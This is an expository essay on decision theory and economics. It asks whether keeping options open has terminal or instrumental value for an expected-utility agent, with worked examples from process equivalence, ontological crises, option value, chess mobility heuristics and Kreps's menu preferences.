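# Is option value terminal or instrumental for an expected-utility agent?

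## Trajectories, choice points and two reasons to value an option

Option value is what an agent would give up to have more options, or to keep an option open for longer. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a robot. For example, a woman who moves abroad might keep a refundable return ticket that she will probably never use. She may be keeping it in case her father falls ill or the new job goes badly. Or she may dislike being unable to go back, and would still dislike it even if she knew she would stay.

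If she keeps the ticket for emergencies, the option has instrumental value for her, meaning that it helps bring about something else she values. If she wants to be able to return whether or not she ever does, the option has terminal value for her, meaning that she values it in itself. Philosophers and economists usually write "intrinsic" instead of "terminal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal value" as another name for it.

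Her own account of her motives may not show whether she values the option terminally or instrumentally. Suppose she says she hates feeling trapped. If the problem is that this feeling keeps her awake, the ticket is a means to sleep, and a pill might work as well. She values the option terminally only if she would still want to be able to return after the pill had worked.

### What an expected-utility agent values

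Decision theory gives the question a sharper form. In its orthodox version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number. To evaluate an action a, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of o given a, and adds up the results:

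EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Say there is one chance in ten that the woman will have to go home, and that the ticket would then save her trouble worth 50. The ticket adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to her expected utility, and she should turn down any refund worth less than that to her. Bring the one chance in ten down to zero and the 5 disappears too. (If she can wait for news before deciding, the sum gets longer, but the ticket still earns its value from the trips it makes possible.)

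The formula keeps terminal and instrumental value separate. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares them to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other. In its example of a sick sister, the utility function assigns values to her living or dying, but not to penicillin. The value of giving her the drug comes from how likely it makes her survival.

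So an option can have terminal value for an expected-utility agent only if having it makes a difference to u, and that depends on what counts as an outcome. The best-known version of expected utility theory, Leonard Savage's, is neutral about how to interpret outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

For an agent that acts over time, one natural choice is to define an outcome as everything that happens. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) define a trajectory as an ordered sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). They treat trajectories as the outcomes in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. An agent can seldom choose a trajectory directly, because chance affects what follows each action. It chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, and the policy determines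 how probable each trajectory is. A utility function over trajectories assigns each one a number, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number.

A choice point is a place in the agent's model of the world where it can take more than one action, and the menu is the set of options open to it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates choice points with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. Before he reaches them, he can order the crew to tie him to the mast, or he can sail on unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he will reach another choice point within earshot of the island, where he can stay with the sirens or carry on home. If he is tied to the mast, he won't face that choice. He foresees that he would stay if he were free to, so he has himself tied up, accepting some humiliation in exchange for a smaller menu. The option of staying has negative instrumental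 value for him, because he minds having it only for where it would lead.

To see where Ulysses was free to choose, one needs the model's branching structure, which specifies the continuations open at each point. A list of complete voyages would not show this.

### Two vending machines

A trace is the visible part of a trajectory, the sequence of its labels. It does not record what else could have happened. A textbook example from the computer science of interacting programs, which goes back to Robin Milner, shows what traces leave out. Two vending machines each take a coin and then give out tea or coffee. With the open machine, the customer chooses the drink after putting in the coin. Once the coin is in the committed machine, only one of the drinks is available, and the customer has no say in which.

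- Open machine: coin, then (tea or coffee)
- Committed machine: (coin, then tea) or (coin, then coffee)

Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, counts a string of actions as a trace of a process if the process can perform those actions in that order. Two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. The two machines are trace equivalent because each can produce only coin–tea, coin–coffee and the beginnings of those sequences. Each sequence can also have the same probability on both machines, for example if customers of the open machine choose tea half the time and the committed machine selects tea half the time.

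A customer can still tell the two machines apart. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) describes a test that amounts to putting in a coin and then asking for coffee. The open machine always passes, but the committed machine sometimes gets stuck because it has already selected tea. You could never detect this from a log of coins and drinks, because it shows only when someone asks for the drink that is no longer available.

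Bisimulation is a relation that detects the difference. It pairs states of one model with states of another so that, whenever two states are paired, every step from either state has a step from the other with the same label, and the two steps lead to states that are also paired with each other. Two models are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

Apt and Olderog show by contradiction that the machines are not bisimilar. If they were, their starting states would be paired. The open machine takes a coin and moves to a state that offers both drinks. The committed machine has to match that step, but it can move only to a state that offers tea alone or to one that offers coffee alone. If it moves to the tea state, that state is paired with the one that offers both drinks, yet coffee can follow only from the state that offers both. If it moves to the coffee state, the same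 mismatch occurs with tea.

CSLib, a library of computer-checked proofs in the Lean language, contains this result. Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, add a formula for the difference between the machines: after every coin, both tea and coffee remain possible. They prove in Lean that the formula is true of the open machine and false of the committed one. This property is modal, meaning that it concerns what is or was possible, and not only what happens. In Skalse and Abate's example, it is a plain fact that the Eiffel Tower is brown and a modal fact that it could have been a different colour.

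Many standards of sameness lie between these two. Van Glabbeek orders eleven, from trace equivalence, the coarsest, to bisimulation, the finest, and the coffee test falls in the middle of the range. When probabilities are added, bisimilarity still implies trace equivalence and is the finer of the two, according to *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020). *Branching Time and Abstraction* calls trace equivalence a "linear time" notion, which treats a process as no more than its possible executions, and bisimulation a "branching time" notion.

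### Moving a goal to a new world model

A utility function refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and that model can change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan. People may face the same problem, since *Embedded Agency* (2019) seems right that everything humans value exists only in high-level models.

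De Blanc's own remedy is a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U gives utilities in the old model, then U applied to φ(s) gives the utility of a new state s. If φ spreads s over several old states, the agent averages their utilities. A program searches for φ and a map back that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the outcome that the state's own model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also agree.

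In de Blanc's example, the agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The program matched the new ends to the old ends and mapped the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with probability about one half. The right-hand square kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which seems right. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and becomes intractable for large models. But it compares what each action leads to from each state, so it is at least sensitive to branching.

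Trace-level goal translation is a cruder procedure that uses only sequences of events. For each trajectory in the new model, it finds an old trajectory with the same trace and copies its utility. This is attractive because the agent's record of what it did and saw can stay the same while the theory behind the record changes. De Blanc considers a related idea, defining utility on sequences of percepts alone, which would avoid the crisis altogether. He finds it unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and any signal to the agent is only a proxy for those changes.

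Matching traces carries over everything that happens and has a label, including the drink, the price, the order of events, how long the customer stood there, and even a bad mood if the model lists moods. It doesn't carry over what else was possible unless someone adds labels for that. The agent didn't need such labels in the old model, because a trajectory lists states as well as actions, while a trace leaves out the states. The open machine has a state from which both drinks can follow, so a utility function over trajectories could reward passing through that state.

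### The shared-trace test

Whether the omission matters depends on whether the agent, by its own standards, can rank the same trace differently against others in two models that both contain it. If it can, trace-level translation loses information that affects the agent's ranking.

A trace has to be compared with other traces because utilities have no absolute size. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. A trace worth 5 in one model and 21 in another may therefore have the same standing in both. That standing depends on how the trace ranks against the alternatives, including gambles over them.

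Suppose there is a water fountain next to each machine. One customer values either drink at 3 and the fountain at 4, and she adds 2 if she chose the drink at the machine herself. She therefore ranks coin–tea above the fountain (5 against 4) when the machine is open, but ranks the same trace below the fountain (3 against 4) when the machine is committed. If she discovers that a machine she thought was open is committed, and copies her utilities by trace, coin–tea keeps its utility of 5 in the new model. She then puts a coin into the machine, even though by her own values she should choose the fountain.

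A coffee drinker values coffee at 10, the fountain at 6, tea at 0, and nothing else. He ranks the traces the same way whichever machine he faces, but he too prefers the open machine, because there he can choose coffee and get 10. The committed machine gives him coffee only half the time, for an expected utility of 5, so he would go to the fountain for 6 instead. Being able to choose is therefore worth 4 to him, and that value is purely instrumental. Trace-level translation loses nothing in his case, because the 4 was never in his utility function and he can recalculate it from whatever model he has.

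The test can be hard to apply. If the old model contains only open machines, a utility of 5 for coin–tea could be 3 for the tea and 2 for the choosing, or 5 for the tea alone. The utilities are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what the agent would prefer if it understood both machines. If the old model contains machines of both kinds, a problem arises earlier, at the copying step. The customer who likes to choose then has two old trajectories with the trace coin–tea, one with utility 5 and the other with utility 3, and the procedure has no rule for which to copy.

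### Damage to the goal and damage to the model

An expected-utility calculation uses utilities and probabilities, and a careless translation can distort either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's framework separates the two, with outcomes as the objects of desire and states of the world as the objects of belief. A careless translation distorted the goal of the customer who likes to choose. Her beliefs about the committed machine may all be accurate, but she still puts in the coin because 5 is more than 4.

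Suppose instead that the coffee drinker uses one model for both machines because they have the same traces. He then plans for the committed machine as though it were open. Expecting coffee for certain, he puts in his coin and gets 5 on average, when the fountain would have given him 6. He does worse because his model of the machine is wrong, not because of any fault in his goal.

Researchers who simplify planning models use a stricter standard than matching traces. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports that Givan, Dean and Greig compared several ways of deciding which states a planner may merge, and judged a probabilistic form of bisimulation the most appropriate. This rule merges two states only if they have the same rewards and, for every action, the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. A planner that followed it would keep the state with both drinks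 separate from the states with one.

We can find out which kind of damage an agent has suffered by giving it a correct model without changing its utilities. The coffee drinker then goes back to the fountain, but the customer who likes to choose still puts in her coin.

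## A planner that waits for information before choosing

The coffee drinker's case suggests a general argument that an expected-utility agent never needs a terminal value for options. An agent with a utility for every complete course of events and an accurate model of the world can work out what any open choice is worth from where the choice might lead. Any preference it has for keeping its options open follows from that calculation, so nobody has to add one separately.

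The argument looks strongest for an agent that learns something before it chooses. Its options can be very valuable to it even though its utility function doesn't include them.

### The umbrella and the hat

A walker leaves home with a closed bag, either red or blue. Outside she sees either rain or sun, each with probability one half, and then takes an umbrella or a hat out of the bag. An umbrella in the rain or a hat in the sun is worth 1 to her, a mismatch is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else.

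In the late-choice model, each bag contains both an umbrella and a hat. In the early-choice model, the red bag contains only an umbrella and the blue bag only a hat, so she has committed herself by the time she sets out. Suppose a log records that she set out, what the weather was and what she took from the bag, but not the bag's colour. The same four traces are possible in both models, with the same utilities:

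| Trace | Utility |
|---|---|
| set out, rain, umbrella | 1 |
| set out, rain, hat | 0 |
| set out, sun, umbrella | 0 |
| set out, sun, hat | 1 |

In the late-choice model she looks at the weather, takes the item that matches and always gets 1. In the early-choice model, either bag suits the weather only half the time. Writing w for the weather and a for the item:

- Late choice: E[maxₐ u(w, a)] = ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1
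- Early choice: maxₐ E[u(w, a)] = max(½, ½) = ½

If she chooses after seeing the weather, the maximum goes inside the expectation, because she can pick the best item for each kind of weather. It goes outside if she has to pick one item for both kinds beforehand. Waiting raises her expected utility by ½, which is her option value, the most she would give up to have both items in the bag.

This difference is never negative. In any weather w, the best item is at least as good as any given item a. The expectation of the maximum is therefore at least E[u(w, a)] for every a, including the a that makes E[u(w, a)] largest.

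Environmental economists use the same difference, an expectation of a maximum minus a maximum of expectations. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, consider whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Development is irreversible, and research may later show that the land is worth more wild. Their option value is the gain from being able to act on that research if the land is still wild, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. They distinguish it from the value of information. If the owner should develop at once with or without the research, the research is worth nothing to her, but the option value can still be positive because it is calculated assuming that she waits.

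### What the four traces leave out

Suppose the walker believes that each of her bags holds both items, then learns that each holds only one. If she copies her utilities to the new model by trace, she keeps her goal, as the coffee drinker did. An umbrella in the rain is still worth 1 and a hat in the rain 0.

Like him, she can still make the wrong choice if she plans from the traces alone. If staying at home is worth 0.7 to her, she should go out only if the late-choice model is true, and she can't determine that from the four traces. She can find out by looking in the bags, without consulting her values.

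The walker's utility function depends only on the weather and the item, so critics' objection that utilities over trajectories can fit any behaviour applies only weakly to it.

### Waiting without a signal

Now suppose the walker has to dress in a windowless porch and sees the weather only when she opens the outer door. She has both items in her bag, but she can't match her choice to the weather because she doesn't know what it is. Either item gives her an expected utility of ½. Tossing a coin also gives her ½, since an average of two options can't beat the better one. She would do just as well with only one item in her bag, so waiting to choose is worth nothing to her.

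A forecast gives an option value in between. If she hears one in the porch that is right with probability q, where q is at least ½, following it gives her an expected utility of q. Her option value is then q − ½, or ¼ if the forecast is right three times out of four.

Without a signal, waiting is worthless only if the walker makes the choice herself whether or not she waits. If the probability of rain is 0.8 and she chooses her own bag, she takes the umbrella and gets an expected utility of 0.8. If someone hands her a one-item bag at random, she gets 0.5. Being able to choose is worth 0.3 to her even if she learns nothing new, because she can use what she already knows.

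This suggests looking for terminal value in a case where the agent will make the choice itself, early or late, and nothing it could learn in the meantime, including news about its own tastes, bears on the choice. If the agent still gives something up to choose late, the calculation above can't explain why.

### When a planner can swap one model for another

Two models with the same traces can call for different plans, so a planner needs its models to agree on more than that. It is enough for them to agree on what the agent would observe after every sequence of actions, given three conditions:

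1. Both models have the same actions and observations, and the agent can attempt any action at any time. If an action is unavailable, the attempt produces an observation such as "not in the bag".
2. For every sequence of actions a₁ … aₙ fixed in advance, both models assign the same probability to every sequence of observations o₁ … oₙ.
3. The agent's utility depends only on its history, which consists of the actions it took and the observations it received.

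If these hold, every policy that chooses actions on the basis of the history has the same expected utility in both models.

To prove this, let hₜ₋₁ be the history before step t, and let π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) be the probability that the policy picks action aₜ after that history. The policy sees only the history, so its choice carries no extra information about anything hidden. The probability of a complete history h = a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ is therefore a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses:

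P(h) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × ∏ P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Later actions can't affect earlier observations, so the second product is simply the probability of observing o₁ … oₙ when the agent carries out a₁ … aₙ as a fixed sequence:

P(h) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × P(o₁ … oₙ | a₁ … aₙ)

The first factor depends only on the policy, and the second is the same in both models by condition 2. A given policy therefore gives each history the same probability in both models, so its expected utility, which is the sum of P(h) · U(h) over all histories, is also the same. Since this is true of every policy, a policy that is best in one model is also best in the other and has the same value in both.

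The proof covers a fixed number of steps. It extends to an infinite future if the agent discounts later events enough that ignoring everything after a sufficiently distant step changes expected utility by an arbitrarily small amount.

The two umbrella models fail condition 2. If the walker takes the red bag and reaches for the hat, she always finds it in the late-choice model and never finds it in the early-choice model. The log of four traces did not show this because it contained no failed attempts.

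Condition 3 rules out utilities that depend on things the agent never observes. Suppose the walker cares whether her brother gets wet in another town, but she will never find out. Two models could agree about everything she observes but disagree about whether he gets wet. A predictive state representation models a system without hidden states, using only the probabilities of "tests", which are observations that would follow particular actions. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) arranges these probabilities in a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each test. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), someone who knew the expected outcome of every test would know everything about the system's state. That may be all a planner needs if its utility depends on its observations, but the matrix has no entry for whether the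 walker's brother gets wet.

### How the condition compares with bisimulation

Castro, Panangaden and Precup relate these probabilities to bisimulation in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. An agent that can't see the state of the world directly can keep a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. They call two belief states strongly bisimilar if every action gives the same probabilities of rewards and observations from both, and if the updated beliefs after each action and observation are again strongly bisimilar. They prove that two belief states are strongly bisimilar exactly when they give the same probabilities of rewards and observations for every fixed sequence of actions.

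Only one updated belief can follow a given belief, action and observation, so the beliefs form a deterministic system. In deterministic systems, trace equivalence and bisimulation are the same relation. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) includes a proof of this. With the committed vending machine, a coin can lead to either of two hidden states, but a customer who tracks her beliefs can have only one belief after putting in the coin, which is that tea and coffee are equally likely.

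Castro and colleagues work with actions fixed in advance, and only conjecture that a similar analysis would hold for policies that react to what happens. The proof above establishes this for expected utility. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) proves a similar theorem, showing that replacing a partially observable model with a model of the agent's information changes neither the optimal value nor the expected cost of corresponding policies.

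Bisimulation between the underlying states of the world is stricter than a planner needs. Castro and colleagues give an example with two starting states and only one action. A later reward is randomly set to 1 or 2, at the first step from one starting state and at the second step from the other. The two states are not bisimilar, even though every sequence of rewards has the same probability from both and an agent with only one action has no use for the difference in timing.

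But a slightly weaker rule for beliefs would lose information a planner needs. Castro and colleagues also define weak belief bisimulation, which compares the probabilities of observations and the probabilities of the next beliefs separately. In a counterexample like theirs, dark clouds come before rain and a clear sky before sun in one world, and the reverse is true in the other. Dark clouds, clear sky, rain and sun each have probability one half in both worlds, so the weak rule treats the worlds as equivalent. A walker who dresses according to the clouds would need opposite policies in the two worlds.

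### A wrong model and a change of goals

The sufficiency argument assumes an accurate model. A planner that wrongly expects to learn nothing will put the maximum outside the expectation instead of inside, and so commit too early. Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a perennial wild relative of corn discovered in remote mountains in Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives.

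In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, and the option value is $0.328 billion. Waiting doesn't forfeit the $3.111 billion, because the planner can still develop later. She should therefore develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the coming research would develop now if the immediate benefits of development were greater by any amount.

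That planner would make the right decision if he added $0.328 billion to the value of leaving the land wild for now. The bonus would only stand in for the calculation he had left out, though anyone reading his accounts might think he valued undeveloped land in itself. If he later added the research to his model, he would have to remove the bonus to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

A change of goals causes a different problem. The walker's late choice was worth 1 because she had the same goal when she opened the bag as when she left home. Suppose instead that she becomes contrary outdoors and always takes the item that doesn't suit the weather. By the standards she has at home, the two-item bag is now worth 0 and a one-item bag is still worth ½. She should give up as much as ½ in expected utility to take the one-item bag instead, as Ulysses in effect did. If she keeps her present goal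 with probability p and becomes contrary otherwise, the two-item bag is worth p, so she should prefer it only if p is greater than ½.

So extra options are guaranteed to do no harm only if the later chooser has the same utility function. Their value, whether positive or negative, is still instrumental, because the walker calculates it from the same four utilities once her model includes how she will behave outdoors. The proof also carries over if we treat her later self as part of the world and that self's actions as things she observes.

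### Counting moves in chess

An agent with an accurate model and a stable goal may still be unable to finish the calculation. This is true of chess programs, even though the rules of chess are a perfect model of the game and the goal is to win.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explains that every chess position is won, drawn or lost for White if both sides play perfectly. An exact evaluation would therefore have only three possible values of 1, 0 and −1. A machine with this evaluation could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. It would have no reason to count legal moves, since a won position with two legal moves is worth as much as one with forty.

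Shannon estimated that a chess game can unfold in about 10¹²⁰ ways, far too many to check. He proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The formula also adds 0.1 × (M − M′) for mobility, where M and M′ are the numbers of legal moves available to White and Black. Other things being equal, a program using this formula would give up a pawn to gain eleven extra moves, as if mobility were valuable in itself.

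Alan Turing designed a chess program that a person could carry out by hand. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, the program added the square root of the number of moves available to each queen, rook, bishop and knight. Increasing a piece's available moves from one to four adds 1 to the score, while increasing them from 16 to 19 adds only about 0.36. *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists mobility among the usual features of a chess evaluation.

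An experiment by Beal and Smith (1994) helps explain why counting moves works. They had a program score positions with random numbers. It played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but quickly became stronger as it looked further. Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, trace this to mobility. The best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few. For numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of n is n/(n + 1), which is ½ for one number, ¾ for three and about 0.91 for ten. A search that picks the best score for itself and the worst for its opponent therefore tends to choose moves that leave it with many replies and its opponent with few.

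Levene and Fenner prove a version of this. If one move never leaves the opponent with more later choices than another move would, and never leaves the player with fewer, the search is at least as likely to choose the first move as the second. Their proof assumes that all positions at a given depth after a move have the same number of continuations, which is only roughly true of real games.

The random scores here play the same role as the weather in the umbrella example, and the value of having many moves is again the expectation of a maximum. A program that has to stop searching can use the number of moves as a rough estimate of the best score it would have found by searching further. *Research Re* (2024) describes evaluation functions in general as compressing part of the search into a single number.

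This would help only if mobility were related to winning. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, counted legal moves in master games. In 78 games that ended decisively by the fortieth move, the winners had a growing lead in mobility. In 380 games where neither side had won material by the twentieth move, the side with more legal moves at that point tended to do better. Slater suggested that a program might play tolerable strategic chess by maximising its lead in mobility over a series of moves.

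Turing objected, in MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, saying in effect that laundry records might show that successful men wash more shirts, but nobody gets ahead by sending more shirts to the wash. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears some moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage. Slater may well be right that mobility helps to bring about a win, and Turing may well be right that pursuing it for its own sake is a bad way to play. On either view, mobility matters only because of its connection with winning.

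*Giraffe* (2015) describes how Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, gave each piece a bonus for the moves available to it. The bonus excluded squares controlled by enemy pawns for a bishop, and squares controlled by enemy bishops, knights or rooks for a queen. Moving to one of these squares would usually lose the piece. An agent that wanted as many options as possible for their own sake would have no obvious reason to exclude them.

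A program can also learn to weigh mobility without being programmed to. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, training a neural network to predict who would win from each position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) fitted a formula to predict the network's evaluations from Stockfish's scores for material, mobility, king safety and other features. Material began to matter in the formula after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and mobility after about 32,000. Because the formula was fitted to the network's outputs, the network may have been tracking something correlated with mobility instead. But the training rewarded only accurate predictions of moves and results, so any weight the network gave to mobility must have come from learning to make those predictions.

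Stockfish dropped its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, and began evaluating positions entirely with neural networks. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, still uses a network. The developers removed the explicit mobility bonus without changing the program's goal of winning.

If the rules changed so that a player won by running out of legal moves, giving each result the same utility as before would preserve the goal. The mobility bonus would now mislead the program, because its designers had fitted it to the branching structure of ordinary chess. Designers who cared only about winning would refit or remove it. If the designers kept it after watching the program lose repeatedly, knowing why, that would be some evidence that they valued mobility in itself.

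## A diner who does not know tomorrow's tastes

The walker with the umbrella knew what she wanted but was unsure about the weather. People can also be unsure about what they will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied how someone chooses a menu today when they will pick one item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a table several months ahead. One restaurant serves only steak, another only chicken, and a third serves both.

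If the diner knew her future tastes, she could rank each menu by its best dish, so that V(A) = max u(b) over the dishes b on menu A. A menu with both steak and chicken would then be worth only as much as the better dish alone. But in Kreps's example, the steak menu is worth 0.9, the chicken menu 0.1 and the menu with both 1, so the diner would give up as much as 0.1 to have chicken added to a menu that already has steak. Ranking menus by their best dish can't explain this, whatever utilities the dishes have.

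Kreps's solution is to let the utility of a dish depend on a taste state, which is a way her tastes might turn out. If she turns out to want steak, steak is worth 0.9 and chicken nothing. If she turns out to want chicken, chicken is worth 0.1 and steak nothing. She orders the best dish in each state, and the value of the menu is the sum:

| Menu | Best dish if she wants steak | Best dish if she wants chicken | Sum |
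|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chicken | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

These utilities already include the chance of each state. For example, if both states have stakes of 1, she has a 90% chance of wanting steak.

### Kreps's axioms

Write A ≽ B if the diner likes menu A at least as much as menu B, A ≻ B if she likes it more, and A ~ B if she likes them equally. Kreps's theorem needs three conditions:

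1. She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
2. Extra dishes never make a menu worse: if A contains every dish on B, then A ≽ B.
3. If adding the dishes on B to A makes no difference, it still makes none once other dishes have joined A: if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every C.

In *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, Nehring and Puppe (1999) restate the third condition in terms of a single dish. If adding a dish improves a long menu, adding it must also improve any shorter menu made from the same dishes.

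For a finite list of dishes, Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when some set S of taste states and some utilities U(b, s) represent it by the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max U(b, s), with the maximum over the dishes b on A.

The formula satisfies the third condition. If adding B to A makes no difference to the sum, then in every state the best dish on A is at least as good as anything on B. That remains true when A gets longer.

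The other direction is more surprising because the taste states have to come from the ranking alone. Nehring and Puppe first complete each menu by adding every dish that would leave its rank unchanged. For each completed menu C, they create a state in which all the dishes on C are equally bad and all other dishes are equally good. We can sum over these states by giving a bad dish utility −w(C) and a good dish utility 0, so that a menu loses w(C) only if all its dishes are on C. We can choose the weights one at a time, from the best completed menu down, so that equally ranked menus have equal total losses and lower-ranked menus have larger ones.

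In Kreps's example, steak disappoints the diner in the state made from the steak menu, a loss of 0.1, and chicken disappoints her in the state made from the chicken menu, a loss of 0.9. The steak menu therefore scores −0.1, the chicken menu −0.9 and the menu with both 0. Adding 1 to each score gives Kreps's numbers.

### What her bookings can't prove

This construction works even if the diner has no doubts about her tastes. Suppose a second diner wants steak every night. Steak is worth 0.9 to her and chicken 0.1, and she gets a further 0.1 from having a choice, whatever she orders. Like the first diner, she values the steak-only menu at 0.9, the chicken-only menu at 0.1 and the menu with both at 1. The two will make identical bookings, even though the first values having chicken on the menu because she might eat it and the second because she likes having the alternative.

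This is the identification problem. Whenever a ranking of menus satisfies Kreps's axioms, some set of taste states makes the value of every option instrumental. So such a ranking can't prove that anyone values options terminally, and the second diner shows that it can't prove they value them only instrumentally either.

Nehring and Puppe give the same formula a reading that allows for terminal value. They treat the states as viewpoints that the diner considers legitimate or reasonable, even if she is certain that she will never adopt some of them. A committed meat-eater might want a vegetarian dish on the menu because vegetarianism seems to her a reasonable way to live. They also mention someone who enjoys imagining all the things she could do while knowing that she won't do them. (If what she values is the enjoyment, the options are still a means to it.)

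They suggest one way the two readings might differ. If two viewpoints are legitimate, a compromise between them should be too. But someone who will want either steak or chicken need not think she might want something in between. If a mixed grill is exactly as good as steak when she wants steak, and exactly as good as chicken when she wants chicken, then adding it to a menu with both dishes gains her nothing. But from a viewpoint halfway between the two, steak and chicken are each worth half as much as the mixed grill, so adding it would improve the menu. A diner who sees no value in adding it fits the reading based on uncertain tastes, but not the one based on viewpoints that allow compromise.

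That test can count against one kind of terminal value, but it can't establish that option value is terminal. Evidence against the instrumental reading would have to come from rankings that break the axioms. For example, a diner might think that two dishes are no better than one, but that a third makes the menu a real choice. Adding fish then improves her menu of steak and chicken but not her menu of steak alone. This ranking breaks the third condition, and no set of taste states can reproduce it. Even then, she might value the third dish because she thinks restaurants with longer menus have better cooks.

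### Different tastes behind the same ranking

Even if we assume that all the value is instrumental, Kreps's theorem doesn't tell us which tastes the diner expects to have. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show this with someone who ranks menus of three items by length. Two quite different sets of tastes produce that ranking. In the first set, she has one favourite each night and is indifferent between the other two dishes. In the second, she is never indifferent:

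| Set of tastes | State | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. The ranking is the same, although the two sets have no taste in common.

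Dekel and colleagues solve this by including lotteries among the dishes. One menu offers steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and a larger menu adds a coin toss between steak and chicken. With the first set of tastes, the new lottery is never better than the original items, and both menus are worth 5. With the second set, the new lottery is the best item in state 2, where it is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 1 each, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. A diner who would pay for the extra lottery therefore can't have the first set of tastes.

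Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini prove that a ranking of menus of lotteries determines the set of possible later tastes, if each of those tastes follows expected utility theory. The result requires some standard conditions and a diner who does not care whether the menu also lists mixtures of its own items. A corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthened the axioms for two of the original paper's three versions of the representation.

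Lotteries also make a taste for long menus easier to detect. If the diner simply wanted more items, she would pay for the menu to list a coin toss between steak and chicken, even though she could toss a coin herself. But the second diner, who gets 0.1 from having a choice, might not count a listed coin toss as a further choice, so this test could fail to detect the terminal value she places on choice.

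Her choice of restaurant also leaves the probabilities of her future tastes undetermined. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, explain that a taste state can matter because it is likely or because the stakes in it are high. The 0.9 for steak could come from a 90% chance of a gain of 1 or a 50% chance of a gain of 1.8, and she would choose the same restaurant in either case.

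### Watching what she orders

Ahn and Sarver also use what the diner orders to narrow the possibilities. Under their first axiom, adding an item makes a menu better only if she has some chance of choosing it. They describe availability as valuable under this axiom "in only an instrumental sense". Given their other assumptions, the axiom holds exactly when any two menus that lead to the same choices with the same probabilities are equally good.

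A second axiom is the converse, that an item she sometimes chooses should make the menu better. It excludes ties, because someone offered two identical steaks may choose either and lose nothing if one is removed. If both axioms hold, the diner correctly anticipates her later tastes, and her bookings and orders together determine the probability of each taste and the relative stakes. If she orders steak on nine nights out of ten, the chance of wanting it is 0.9 and the stakes in the two states are equal. If she orders it half the time, the gain is 1.8 when she wants steak and 0.2 when she wants chicken.

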